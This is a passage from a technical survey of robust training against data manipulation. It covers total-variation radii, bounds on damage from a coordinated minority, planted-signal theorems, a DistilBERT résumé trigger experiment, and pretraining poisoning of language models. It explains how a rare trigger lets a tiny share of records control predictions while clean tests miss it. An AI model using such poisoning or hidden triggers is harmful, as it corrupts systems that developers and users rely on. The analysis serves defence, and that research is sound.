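Their convergence theorems for training on preference comparisons depend on a lemma that is false as stated. According to the lemma, the shortfall of a batch shrinks to zero at a rate of about $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ for every bounded loss. Suppose one record in a million has loss 1, the rest have loss 0, and $r=0.2$. The true worst case is just over 0.2. Nine in ten batches of 100,000 miss the bad record and give a worst case of 0, so the average shortfall is about 0.18, but the lemma allows at most 0.05. The error in the proof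 is that it bounds the root mean square of the weights above by their mean, when a root mean square is never smaller than the mean. The algorithm may still work well, and the bound of order $G/n$ from Levy and colleagues is a valid replacement when the losses have no isolated peaks.

### How much shift a tail level assumes

Many papers that report "DRO" train on a tail average and give its level $q$, not a radius. The corresponding total-variation radius is $1-q$. If a distribution $Q$ gives no outcome more than $1/q$ times its probability under $P$, then $qQ\le P$, so $P$ is a mixture of $Q$, with weight $q$, and another distribution, with weight $1-q$. Hence $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le 1-q$. The distance is exactly $1-q$ when $Q$ is concentrated on the worst-fitted fraction $q$, because that set of outcomes has probability 1 under $Q$ and $q$ under $P$.

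Training on the worst-fitted fifth of the data therefore allows for a shift of 0.8. Guarding against a shift of 0.05 requires a level of 0.95, which means training on the worst-fitted 95% of the data. The table applies the conversion to the ten losses, whose mean is 0.55. The last column is higher because the total-variation worst case also includes the maximum term.

| Tail level $q$ | Largest weight relative to ERM | Largest TV shift allowed | Tail average | Worst case over the TV ball of that radius |
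|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Such large shifts make sense when researchers want to serve a small subgroup well. In the digit experiment of Levy and colleagues, the training data contain 60,000 handwritten digits and 600 typed ones. Typed digits are about 1% of the data, so a test set of only typed digits is at distance 0.99 from the training data. Good results in that setting are weak evidence that a method will help a learner who suspects that a few per cent of its records are false. Mandal and colleagues state their radii directly, from 0.1 to 1.0, so even the smallest is well above a few per cent.

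### The distance between a sample and its source

So far the ball has been centred on the dataset, but the guarantee is supposed to cover the source distribution, which the learner has only sampled. If the data are continuous, the total-variation distance between the two is 1, its maximum, for every sample size. For example, suppose the outcomes are exact heights, and let $B$ be the set of heights in the dataset. The dataset gives $B$ probability 1, but the source gives it probability 0 because any exact height has probability 0. A ball around the dataset therefore contains a continuous source only if it contains every distribution, as Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) point out for a broader class of divergences in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

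With finitely many possible outcomes, the distance does shrink. Farokhi (2023), in *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance*, uses a known bound for $K$ outcomes and $N$ independent records. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the dataset lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{K,\;2\ln(2/\delta)\}}{N}}$$

of its source. For $K=100$ and $N=10{,}000$ this is 0.1. If the learner also allows for 5% manipulation, the distances add and the radius becomes 0.15, with most of it spent on sampling error. To bring the sampling part down to 0.01 would take a million records. And $K$ is seldom as small as 100. Images of 28 by 28 black or white pixels have about $10^{236}$ possible outcomes, so although everything on a computer is finite, the bound is no help there.

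A guarantee on the loss can hold even if the ball does not contain the source, as long as the average losses on the sample are close to the true ones for every model that training might choose. This property is called uniform convergence. For example, training might choose among 1,000 models, fixed in advance, with losses between 0 and 1. For 10,000 records, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expectation) implies that, with probability 95%, no model's expected loss exceeds its sample average by more than about 0.022. If the clean distribution is within $r$ of the training distribution, every model's clean loss is then at most its sample average plus $0.022+r$. This bound does not depend on the number of possible outcomes, so it also applies to continuous data.

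When there are infinitely many candidate models, the bound depends on how flexible the class is instead of how many models it contains. One measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Liu and colleagues object that such bounds can be loose for a particular problem and that the flexibility of a class can be hard to determine. They propose smoothing instead, which combines the divergence with a distance that tolerates small movements. For example, if 100 points sit at the centres of 100 equal intervals between 0 and 1, their total-variation distance from a uniform distribution over the same range is 1. But every draw from the uniform distribution is within 0.005 of the centre of its interval, so the distance is 0 if movements of up to 0.005 are ignored.

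Liu and colleagues smooth the Kullback–Leibler divergence in this way. For a wide class of losses, the probability that the true loss exceeds the predicted one then falls exponentially with the sample size, at a nearly optimal rate, and the guarantee does not depend on how flexible the models are. A Wasserstein ball alone would need more data if it had to contain the source distribution. In ten dimensions, halving its radius takes about a thousand times as much data. Smoothing requires a meaningful distance between outcomes, however, and Farokhi notes that any distance between categories such as male and female can be artificial.

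### Setting the radius

More data reduce sampling error but not the share of records that a minority has falsified, so the two problems require different radii. Kuhn and colleagues summarize results by Blanchet and Shapiro on radii that shrink as the dataset grows. If the radius shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$, DRO behaves like ERM. At exactly that rate, the robust term is about as large as the sampling noise, and at a slower rate the robust term dominates. A radius meant to protect against manipulation has to stay fixed, so with enough data the robust term will outweigh the noise.

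A fixed radius is unnecessary when the noise process is known, as in Farokhi's own problem. Suppose a survey protects privacy by flipping each yes-or-no answer with a known probability of 0.2, and 26% of the recorded answers are yes. The true share $p$ satisfies $0.8p+0.2(1-p)=0.26$, so it is 10%. A ball around the recorded data that ignored how the noise arose would need a radius of at least 0.16 to contain the true distribution, however many people answered. Farokhi instead includes only distributions that would resemble the data after the known noise, and the radius then shrinks to zero as records accumulate. When a minority manipulates the data, the rule for altering records is unknown, so the radius has to be based on an estimate of the minority's size.

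The simplest way to choose the radius is to assume what share of the records comes from bad contributors. If 2% of the contributors are bad and they supply 10% of the records, the radius should be 0.1.

An audit can replace part of the assumption about the radius. If a checker examines 300 records chosen at random and finds none altered, the altered share is below 1% with 95% confidence. If the checker finds 10 altered records among 500, the estimated share is 2%, with an upper limit of about 3.4%. These figures assume that the checker recognizes every altered record. An audit of submitted records also cannot detect records that someone withheld.

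A learner with a trusted clean sample can also train a classifier to tell clean records from training records. If, on fresh data, the classifier flags 12% of the training records and 5% of the clean ones, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.07, apart from sampling error, because the probability of being flagged differs by that much. *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025) uses this lower bound, known as the classifier's informedness, to compare computer-generated graphs with real ones. The bound can show that a radius is too small but not that it is large enough, since a weak classifier may miss a real difference.

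Because the right radius is usually unknown, Levy and colleagues recommend using validation data to choose it in a related problem. The chosen radius then depends on which validation data are used. In the running example, where 10% of outcomes are 1, validation records from the training distribution lead to $c=0.1$ and hence a radius of zero. Records in which 20% of outcomes are 1 lead to $c=0.2$ and a radius of 0.1. The validation set therefore has to contain the kind of shift the learner is meant to withstand, and the minority must not have contributed to the set.

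The same example shows what happens when the radius is too small. Suppose the learner sets $r=0.05$, which gives $c=0.15$ and a guaranteed loss of 0.1275, and the share of ones then doubles to 20%. The actual loss is 0.1625, which breaks the guarantee but is still lower than the ERM constant's loss of 0.17. When losses lie between 0 and 1, the actual loss can exceed the guaranteed loss by at most the amount by which the shift exceeds the radius.

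If no shift occurs, training with a radius $r$ of up to 0.4 adds $r^2$ to the loss of 0.09. The increase is negligible at $r=0.05$, but at $r=0.4$ the learner predicts one half and the loss reaches 0.25. Farokhi's general rule is that the set of distributions must be large enough to contain the true one and small enough to avoid overly conservative decisions.

Mandal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the radius for their scoring models. The average benchmark score was 72.3 with ordinary training and 72.9 at a radius of 0.2, a difference within the reported error. It fell to 61.0 at 0.4 and to 46.4 at 1.0, where each update uses only the worst-fitted example in its batch. But when they trained a language model directly on the preference data, its accuracy on held-out data from the same source rose from 60.9% to 64.5% as the radius went from zero to 1.0. That test involved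 no shift, so the best-scoring radius is not an estimate of how far the data have moved.

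## How far a coordinated minority can move an ordinary learner

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), has no defence against manipulation, but if the loss is bounded, a small minority can do only limited damage to the model's average performance on clean data. The same minority can still control nearly every prediction on inputs that contain a pattern it chooses, because such inputs are too rare in clean data to affect the average much.

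### The limit on average loss

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the training distribution $P$ is within total-variation distance α of the clean distribution $P_0$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model with the smallest expected loss on $P$, and $\theta_0$ the model with the smallest expected loss on $P_0$. The expected loss of any fixed model differs by at most α between the two distributions, so

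$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\hat\theta)]\le\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\hat\theta)]+\alpha\le\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta_0)]+\alpha\le\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta_0)]+2\alpha.$$

The middle step holds because no model does better than $\hat\theta$ on $P$. The α appears twice because manipulation can make a bad model's loss seem lower by up to α and the best model's loss seem higher by up to α. A minority of 1% can therefore raise the clean error rate to at most two percentage points above the best available rate.

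The limit is about half as large under Huber's mixture, $P=(1-\alpha)P_0+\alpha R$. Since $\hat\theta$ does at least as well as $\theta_0$ on the whole mixture, any loss it adds on the clean part has to be offset on $R$, where the saving is at most 1:

$$(1-\alpha)\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\hat\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta_0)]\bigr)\le\alpha\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{R}[\ell(\theta_0)]-\mathbb{E}_{R}[\ell(\hat\theta)]\bigr)\le\alpha.$$

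The extra clean loss is thus at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or 1.01 percentage points for a minority of 1%.

Sampling error adds to both limits. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidate models and 10,000 records, the first limit becomes $2\alpha+0.046$ and holds with probability 95%.

The proof also requires the learner to minimize the same bounded loss that measures its performance. Classifiers usually fail this condition. We judge them by their errors but train them on a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, which is smooth and unbounded. Suppose a classifier has one parameter $w$ and predicts the sign of $wx$. In 99% of the records, either $x=1$ with label $+1$ or $x=-1$ with label $-1$, so any positive $w$ is right on all of them. The minority submits the remaining 1% with $x=1{,}000$ and label $-1$. A learner that counted errors would still choose a positive $w$, which is wrong on 1%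 of the training data, whereas a negative $w$ is wrong on 99%. Cross-entropy training minimizes

$$0.99\,\ln(1+e^{-w})+0.01\,\ln(1+e^{1000w}).$$

At $w=0$ the slope of this expression is $-0.495+5=4.505$, so its minimum lies at a negative $w$. The trained classifier then gets every clean record wrong. This attack would have failed if the learner had rejected inputs outside $[-1, 1]$.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, calculate how large a minority must be to make a learner choose a particular model $\theta^*$. They assume a strictly convex loss, so that the minimum is the one point where the average gradient is zero. The minority submits records whose gradient at $\theta^*$ points in the opposite direction to the clean gradient and cancels it. If $g_0$ is the average gradient of the clean data at $\theta^*$ and $g_R$ that of the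 submitted records, a minority of size

$$\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_R\rVert+\lVert g_0\rVert}$$

is enough. In the running example with a constant prediction and squared loss, suppose that the clean outcomes are all 0 and the minority wants the constant 0.1. The clean gradient there is 0.2 and a fabricated 1 has a gradient of $-1.8$, so the minority needs 10% of the data. If it may report 1,000 instead of 1, it needs only 0.01%. The minority's power over an unbounded loss thus depends as much on the values it may submit as on its share of the records.

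The loss of a neural network is not convex, but Hardt and colleagues prove that a minority can still steer gradient descent to a chosen model if it can submit new data at every step and its records can outweigh the gradient from the clean data along the whole path.

### Why no learner can avoid all of the loss

Suppose all cases have the same input, so the learner only has to decide which of two labels to predict. Label 1 has probability $0.5+\alpha$ in one possible clean distribution and $0.5-\alpha$ in another. A minority of size $\alpha$ can turn either distribution into an even split by relabelling. The learner then sees the same training distribution either way, so it cannot tell the two clean distributions apart, even with more data.

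With $\alpha=0.05$, the clean share of label 1 is either 55% or 45%, and the lowest possible error rate is 45% in both cases. A learner that predicts 1 has an error rate of 45% in the first case and 55% in the second, and a learner that predicts 0 has the opposite results. So every deterministic learner has an excess error of $2\alpha$ in one of the two cases, which equals the upper limit for ERM. A learner that flips a fair coin has an error rate of 50% in both cases, an excess of $\alpha$. No other randomization has a smaller worst case, because predicting 1 with probability $p$ gives an excess of $2\alpha(1-p)$ in the first case and $2\alpha p$ in the second, and the larger of these is at least $\alpha$.

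This result applies to every learner, including the robust ones in later sections. But it requires the clean labels to be close to evenly split. If 90% of the clean labels were 1, relabelling 5% of the data would leave the prediction unchanged.

When there are many different inputs, the minority can choose which ones to target. A learner that minimizes errors and can treat each input separately predicts the most common label for each one. To bring an input to a tie, the minority has to relabel half the difference between the shares of the data that have that input's two most common labels. If an input makes up 10% of the data and its labels split 60 to 40, those shares are 6% and 4%, so a tie requires relabeling 1% of the data. If an input makes up 0.1% of the data and its labels split 75 to 25, a tie requires only 0.025%. A minority of 1% can therefore bring one such common input to a tie,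 or forty such rare ones. Either choice can raise the clean error by up to 2 percentage points. A much smaller minority is enough to target a single rare input.

### Planting a signal

Hardt and colleagues formalize this observation as a theorem. In their example, a group of freelancers alter their own data to influence a platform's model. The researchers regard this as a legitimate use of the workers' data, but the same mathematics applies to a hostile group.

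A fraction α of the population joins the group, and its members resemble everyone else before they change their data. Each member changes a record's input $x$ to $g(x)$ and replaces its label $y$ with a target label $y^*$. For a résumé, $g$ might insert an unusual character and $y^*$ might be "software developer". The company therefore trains on Huber's mixture, with the distribution of the altered records, $P^*$, in place of $R$.

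The success $S(\alpha)$ is the probability that the trained classifier $f$ predicts $y^*$ when someone applies the same change to a fresh clean input:

$$S(\alpha)=\Pr_{x\sim P_0}\{f(g(x))=y^*\}.$$

The theorem gives a lower bound on this success:

$$S(\alpha)\ge 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

It uses three quantities besides α:

- ξ is an upper limit on how often the signal occurs in clean data, that is, on the probability under $P_0$ of the set of all inputs $g(x)$. An unusual character has a small ξ.
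- Δ measures how strongly the clean data favour another label when the signal is present. For each input with the signal, take the clean probability of its most common label and subtract that of $y^*$. Δ is the largest of these differences.
- ε measures how far the classifier is from optimal, and is itself a total-variation distance. The classifier is ε-optimal if it predicts the most probable label for every input under some distribution within distance ε of $P$. When $\varepsilon=0$, it does so under $P$.

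Suppose that the minority is 1% of the population, the signal occurs in one clean case in a thousand, Δ is 0.5 and the classifier is optimal. Then

$$S(0.01)\ge1-99\times0.5\times0.001=0.9505,$$

so the minority controls at least 95% of predictions on inputs with the signal.

For $\varepsilon=0$ the proof is short. An optimal classifier predicts $y^*$ on an input $x$ with the signal whenever the minority's records outweigh the clean evidence for any other label, which happens if

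$$\alpha P^*(x)>(1-\alpha)\,\Delta\,P_0(x).$$

Where the inequality fails, the minority's share $\alpha P^*(x)$ is no larger than the right-hand side. The right-hand sides sum to at most $(1-\alpha)\Delta\xi$ over all inputs with the signal, so dividing by $\alpha$ gives an upper bound on the share of failures.

The bound can be far below the actual success rate. If $g$ turns every input into the same pattern, there is only one such inequality, and in the example it holds once α exceeds about 0.0005. A minority of 0.1% would then succeed every time, although the theorem guarantees only 50%.

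The term in ε is wrong as stated. With $\alpha=0.01$, a classifier trained only on clean data is 0.01-optimal for the manipulated data, because the two distributions are within 0.01 of each other. The theorem would then guarantee a success rate of about 94%, but the actual rate is zero if another label is more common in the clean data for every input with the signal.

The proof has two faults. First, it treats every distribution within total-variation distance ε of $P$ as a mixture that keeps a share $1-\varepsilon$ of $P$, which confuses total-variation contamination with Huber's model. Second, it subtracts from the overall success rate a threshold meant for the probability of a single input. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, point out the first fault and apply their own threshold to each input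 separately.

A correct term follows from the budget argument. To overturn the prediction on an input, the nearby distribution has to close the gap between $y^*$ and its strongest competitor. A total-variation distance of ε allows changes that add up to at most $2\varepsilon$ over all outcomes, so this is also the largest total gap it can close. The bound becomes

$$S(\alpha)\ge1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi-\frac{2\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

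The classifier's suboptimality therefore has to be small compared with α, not just compared with 1. In the example, $\varepsilon=0.0005$ lowers the guaranteed success from 95% to 85%, and $\varepsilon=0.005$ removes the guarantee. A minority has less power over a poorly trained model than the original theorem implies.

### Why clean accuracy barely changes

The 95% success rate is consistent with the limit of two percentage points on the extra clean error because the two figures are averages over different distributions. The clean error is an average over $P_0$, where the signal has probability at most 0.001. The success rate is an average over inputs to which someone has added the signal, where its probability is 1. The total-variation distance between the two distributions is therefore at least 0.999, and a guarantee for a radius of 0.01 does not apply to a shift of that size.

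The planted signal causes less than half of the damage that the limit allows. An optimal classifier changes its predictions only on inputs with the signal, so its clean error rises by at most $\Delta\xi=0.0005$, or 0.05 percentage points. The table shows how the guaranteed success grows with the size of the minority while this bound stays the same.

| Minority α | Guaranteed success of the signal | General limit on extra clean error ($2\alpha$) | Largest extra clean error from this signal |
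|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2 points | 0.05 points |
| 0.5% | 90% | 1 point | 0.05 points |
| 1% | 95% | 2 points | 0.05 points |
| 5% | 99% | 10 points | 0.05 points |

An ordinary test on clean data would probably not reveal the signal. If the classifier's error rate is around 10%, the standard error on 10,000 test records is 0.3 percentage points, six times the largest change the signal could cause.

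Protecting rare inputs requires a guarantee for each prediction, such as the certificates described in a later section. A smaller radius would not help, because the bound on average loss is already correct and the damage to rare inputs adds very little to that average. Training against the worst case can make the damage worse, because it gives more weight to badly fitted records and so increases the minority's effective size.

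Removing an association from common data is much harder than planting one on rare inputs, because the minority has to outweigh the evidence in everyone else's data, while a rare signal meets almost no opposing evidence. Hardt and colleagues also consider a minority that wants the classifier to ignore some feature, such as video length. They measure how informative the feature is about the label by τ, the average over clean inputs of the largest change in any label's probability when the feature is removed. Against an optimal classifier, the minority succeeds at a rate of at least $1-2\tau(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, where α is its share of the population. If τ is 0.05, a guarantee of 90% requires half the population.

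### The résumé experiment

To test the theory, Hardt and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on résumés from a freelance platform. The task was to predict which of ten software and IT skills each person has. The dataset contains 29,783 résumés, 25,000 of them for training. They started with DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text, and trained it for five passes through the résumés. The signal was a rarely used dash inserted after every 20 words. They then added the same dash to all the test résumés and counted how often the model predicted the target skill.

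When members could change both the text and the label, the attack consistently worked with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. The clean data contained almost no competing evidence about the dash, as the theorem requires.

Members often cannot change their own labels. In the second version of the experiment, only people who already had the target skill took part, and they changed only the text. The model listed the target skill among its predictions once about 10% of the people with that skill took part, but the skill did not consistently become its top prediction. That level of participation is about 1% of the dataset for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers, or roughly 250 to 1,250 résumés.

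The corresponding theorem suggests why. Let $p$ be the smallest probability that the target label has for any clean input. With an optimal classifier, the guaranteed success without label changes is

$$1-\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\xi}{\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha=0.01$, $\xi=0.001$ and $p=0.1$, this is only 10%, but it rises to 90% if $p=0.5$. A minority without control over labels can use only the records that already have the target label, and these are scarce when $p$ is small. Hardt and colleagues checked this explanation by replacing some training labels with random ones, which gives every input some chance of having the target label. Even a small share of random labels greatly increased the minority's control over the top prediction.

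Two further results agree with the theory. Models trained for fewer passes were harder to influence, as expected if the minority's power depends on how close the classifier is to optimal. Changing the spacing of the dash from 10 to 50 words made little difference, since the signal is equally rare in clean data at any spacing. However, all this evidence comes from one dataset and one small model, and the theorem does not predict the exact thresholds.

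### Small samples, mistakes and rival groups

The theorem assumes unlimited data, and its quantities ξ and Δ depend on a clean distribution that the minority does not know. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) derives a version for $n$ members among $N$ records that the members can calculate from their own data before they change anything. In this version, each input with the signal has its own threshold for how large the minority must be to overcome it, so the guaranteed success rises in steps as the group grows.

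In this version the number of members matters as well as their share, because a larger group can estimate the clean distribution more accurately. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, since the same share then means more members. The extra members improve what the group can prove in advance, which can be far less than what it can achieve. With a 1% share, two labels, 95% confidence, an optimal classifier and a single signal pattern that never appears in the members' unaltered data, the bound guarantees nothing until the group has about 120,000 members. In the résumé experiment, fewer than 125 were enough. Much of this gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events, and Gauthier and colleagues note that a sharper inequality could replace it.

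They also improve the strategy for members who cannot change their labels. Those with the wrong label remove the signal from their records, for example by deleting the unusual character, so that none of the group's records weakens the association.

Real groups also make mistakes. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) divides the group into a fraction $\alpha_1$ that follows the instructions and a fraction $\alpha_2$ that does not. Mistaken records that contain the signal but carry another label lower the guaranteed success. The reduction is proportional to $\alpha_2/\alpha_1$, so it can be severe even if the whole group is tiny compared with the population.

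A repeat of the résumé experiment used 20,000 training résumés and ran every condition 15 times. Some members inserted the wrong character, and in some conditions their label was also random. When 0.5% of the population took part, errors in both the character and the label reduced success from nearly 100% to below 60%, while errors in the character alone did little harm.

One comparison shows that members' mistakes can work against a group as well as reduce its number of correct records. A group of 0.25% with 10% of its members in error did better than a group of 0.5% with 40% in error, even though the smaller group contributed about 45 correct résumés and the larger one about 60. The larger group's 40 mistaken résumés must therefore have weakened its effect. In the theory, they should not do this, because a résumé with a different character does not contain the signal at all. The model probably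 treats similar characters as related, which is how Karan and colleagues explain an earlier finding that two groups using different characters can undermine each other.

The results of Battiloro and colleagues cover any number of groups. Suppose three groups each make up 1% of the population. If they plant the same label on the same pattern, they have the same effect as one group of 3%. If they use unrelated patterns, each has only the effect of a 1% group. If they plant different labels on the same pattern, they cancel each other out and none is guaranteed success. In all three cases the manipulated data lie within total-variation distance 0.03 of the clean data, so the general limit on extra clean loss is the same whether or not the groups coordinate.

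Battiloro and colleagues compared their guarantees with trained classifiers on synthetic and US Census data, using two groups that together made up 30% of the records. Boosted decision trees never fell below the guaranteed success. Logistic regression fell below it in 2 of 60 comparisons, both on synthetic data where a linear model was too simple to be close to optimal. The bound guaranteed nothing in 17 of the 60 configurations, so those comparisons could not have contradicted it.

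### Pretraining of language models

Language models first learn from enormous collections of text, a stage called pretraining. Anyone who can publish online may be able to contribute, but only a tiny share of the total. In an October 2025 study, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute argued that an attack may succeed with roughly the same number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the training set.

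If that is right, the fraction α is a poor measure of the danger from a planted signal. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 poisoned documents are enough. They make up 0.1% of a million documents but only 0.0001% of a billion. The limit $2\alpha$ falls from 0.002 to 0.000002, yet the attack works equally well in both cases. An audit also becomes less useful as the collection grows. A random sample of 300 documents would contain at least one poisoned document about 26% of the time in the smaller collection and 0.03% of the time in the larger one.

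A constant number of poisoned documents is consistent with the planted-signal theorem, under which the share needed for a given level of success is roughly proportional to ξ, the signal's frequency in clean data. If the signal occurs naturally at a fixed rate, the number of competing clean documents grows with the collection, and so does the number of poisoned documents needed. If the signal never occurs naturally, no clean documents compete with the poisoned ones, and the minority needs only enough examples for the model to learn the association. The theorem does not specify how many that is. A defender who wants to limit planted signals should therefore count the documents from untrusted sources as well as estimate their share.

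The share is more informative about overall quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study how much worse a language model becomes on clean text as the poisoned fraction grows. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their data contained poison, and compared their perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token, so that lower is better). Their poisoned fractions are larger than those in research on targeted attacks, and they did not test for planted signals. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law,

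$$\frac{\text{perplexity with poison}}{\text{perplexity without poison}}-1\approx C\,\alpha^a,$$

with an exponent $a$ that was not a whole number. Both $C$ and $a$ changed during training and with the size of the model.

A fractional exponent is surprising because smooth problems generally give $a=2$. A small amount of poisoned data moves the learned parameters by a distance proportional to $\alpha$. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that distance. In the running example, where clean outcomes are 0 and a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes are fabricated 1s, ERM predicts $\alpha$ and its clean loss is $\alpha^2$, so halving the minority reduces the damage to a quarter.

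Halder and colleagues prove that a fractional exponent requires something that breaks this smoothness. Their candidate is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples reduces the effect of poison but also loses some of that information. The best compromise depends on the amount of poison, and this dependence produces the fractional exponent.

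Halder and colleagues solve a simple regression model of this kind exactly. Values above $t$ have probability $t^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ means heavier tails. When the numbers of parameters and records grow in proportion, the extra loss on clean data scales as $\alpha^{q/(q+2)}$. When data are plentiful relative to parameters, it scales as $\alpha^{2-2/q}$. For $q=4$ the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so removing nine tenths of the poison would reduce the damage by a factor of about 4.6 in the first case and 32 in the second, compared with 100 for a smooth problem. Simulations of the regression model confirm these exponents. The extension to language models, in which limited training time takes the place of the limit on extreme examples, is a hypothesis.

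An exponent of 2/3 would be impossible under the $2\alpha$ limit, because $\alpha^{2/3}$ is much larger than $2\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small. The limit does not apply to the regression model because its squared loss is unbounded and its data remain scarce relative to its parameters. Cross-entropy in a language model is normally unbounded too. For such models, a bound on the poisoned fraction does not by itself bound the damage. To bound the damage, the learner would also have to measure that model's scaling law, since the exponent from a smaller model or an earlier stage of training may not apply.

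## When worst-case training gives the minority more weight

Worst-case training gives more weight to records the model fits badly, in case such records are more common in future data. If a manipulating minority fabricated those records, the model will fit the fabrications more closely.

In the running example, where a tenth of the training outcomes are 1, pessimistic training with $r=0.1$ raises the prediction from ERM's 0.1 to 0.2. This is correct if those outcomes come from a genuine subgroup whose share is about to double. If a minority planted them, the correct prediction is 0, and pessimistic training has twice ERM's error.

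The guarantee still holds in the planted case, since the clean loss of 0.04 is well below the worst-case loss of 0.16. But ERM's clean loss is only 0.01. Worst-case training has a higher clean loss because it guards against a distribution with 20% ones. That distribution will never occur, but this could not have been determined from the training data.

### Reweighting cannot supply missing labels

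Suppose the minority inserts an unusual character that nobody else uses into its résumés and labels them all "software developer". A restricted ball only reweights outcomes already in the training data, so every résumé with the character has the planted label in every distribution in the ball. A larger radius changes how often the character can appear but never adds a correct label for it. The ball also contains the clean distribution, but that distribution gives the character probability zero, so it doesn't affect what the model should predict for résumés with the character.

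The full ball does include distributions in which the character appears with correct labels, but they make no difference to a learner that counts errors. If a classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of the training data, the adversary can move a further $r$ of probability onto outcomes it gets wrong, so the classifier's worst-case error is $\min(e+r, 1)$. Because $r$ is the same for every classifier, the one with the fewest training errors also has the smallest worst-case error, and pessimistic training can do no better than ERM at rejecting the planted label. The minority can gain weight only if the learner uses a graded loss, such as squared loss or cross-entropy, or a method that reweights records explicitly.

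### Effective size

Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, measure this gain by the minority's effective size, which is its share of the data after the training method has applied its weights. If a record $z$ has weight $w(z)$, then

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[\,w(z)\,\mathbf{1}\{z\text{ comes from the minority}\}]}{\mathbb{E}_P[w(z)]}.$$

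When the weights are equal, the effective size $\alpha_{\text{eff}}$ equals $\alpha$. In the running example, the least favourable distribution doubles the weight of the ones, so $\alpha_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.2, the same as the pessimistic constant.

A total-variation ball limits the effective size directly. Imagine that each record carries a hidden tag naming its contributor. The weights depend only on the record, so the tags do not change the distance between the original and the reweighted data. "This record comes from the minority" is then an event with probability α, and by the definition of total variation no distribution in the ball can raise that probability by more than $r$. Hence

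$$\alpha_{\text{eff}}\le\alpha+r.$$

The adversary reaches this limit when the minority's records differ from everyone else's and the whole budget goes to them.

Adding $r$ to the effective size matters most when the minority is tiny. With $r=0.1$, a minority of 0.1% could have an effective size of 10.1%, about a hundred times its real share. Tail-average training at the same radius has a much smaller effect. At level $q$, no record gets more than $1/q$ times its ordinary weight, so the effective size is at most $\alpha/q$, or 0.11% for $q=0.9$. The difference comes from the maximum term in the total-variation worst case. At a level of 0.2, however, tail-average training can multiply the minority's share by five.

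Proposition 3.1 of Ben-Dov and colleagues gives a different formula, for a family of divergences $D$ that includes total variation. If $P^*$ is the distribution of the minority's records, the ball is supposed to contain a mixture in which the minority's share is

$$\alpha+\frac{r}{D(P^*,P)}.$$

For total variation, the formula can give a share above the limit just derived. If the minority's records do not overlap with the clean data, the distance from $P^*$ to $P$ is $1-\alpha$, and the formula gives $\alpha+r/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $r=0.25$, this puts the minority's share at 100%, but the true maximum is 75%.

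The error is in one line of the proof, which has $D(P^*,P)$ on both sides of an inequality that can hold only if the divergence is zero. Because $P$ already contains a share $\alpha$ of $P^*$, convexity instead gives $D(P^*,P)\le(1-\alpha)\,D(P^*,P_0)$. With this correction the share becomes $\alpha+r/D(P^*,P_0)$, which equals $\alpha+r$ for total variation when the minority's records never occur in clean data. (If they sometimes do, this mixing share can be larger than $\alpha+r$, but it is then no longer the effective size as defined above.) The correction makes little difference for small minorities. With $\alpha=r=0.1$, the printed formula gives 0.211 and the corrected one 0.2.

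Either version shows only that the ball contains a distribution in which the minority has more weight. Whether worst-case training optimises for that distribution depends on the loss. In the running example, if a share $s$ of outcomes are 1, the best constant has a loss of $s(1-s)$, which is largest at one half. The least favourable distribution is therefore the one whose share of ones is closest to one half. With $r=0.1$, worst-case training raises a small group's share from 10% to 20%, but it lowers a large group's share from 70% to 60%, and the pessimistic constant is then 0.6.

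### Training twice

Many methods for protecting subgroups reweight the data without an explicit ball. Just Train Twice (JTT) works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, but stop early or regularize it heavily so that it learns only the main patterns.
2. Mark every training record that this classifier gets wrong.
3. Train the final classifier with each marked record counted λ times.

Let $P_{E\mid C}$ be the initial classifier's error rate on the minority's records and $P_E$ its error rate on all records. Ben-Dov and colleagues show that

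$$\alpha_{\text{eff}}=\alpha\,\frac{\lambda P_{E\mid C}+(1-P_{E\mid C})}{\lambda P_E+(1-P_E)}.$$

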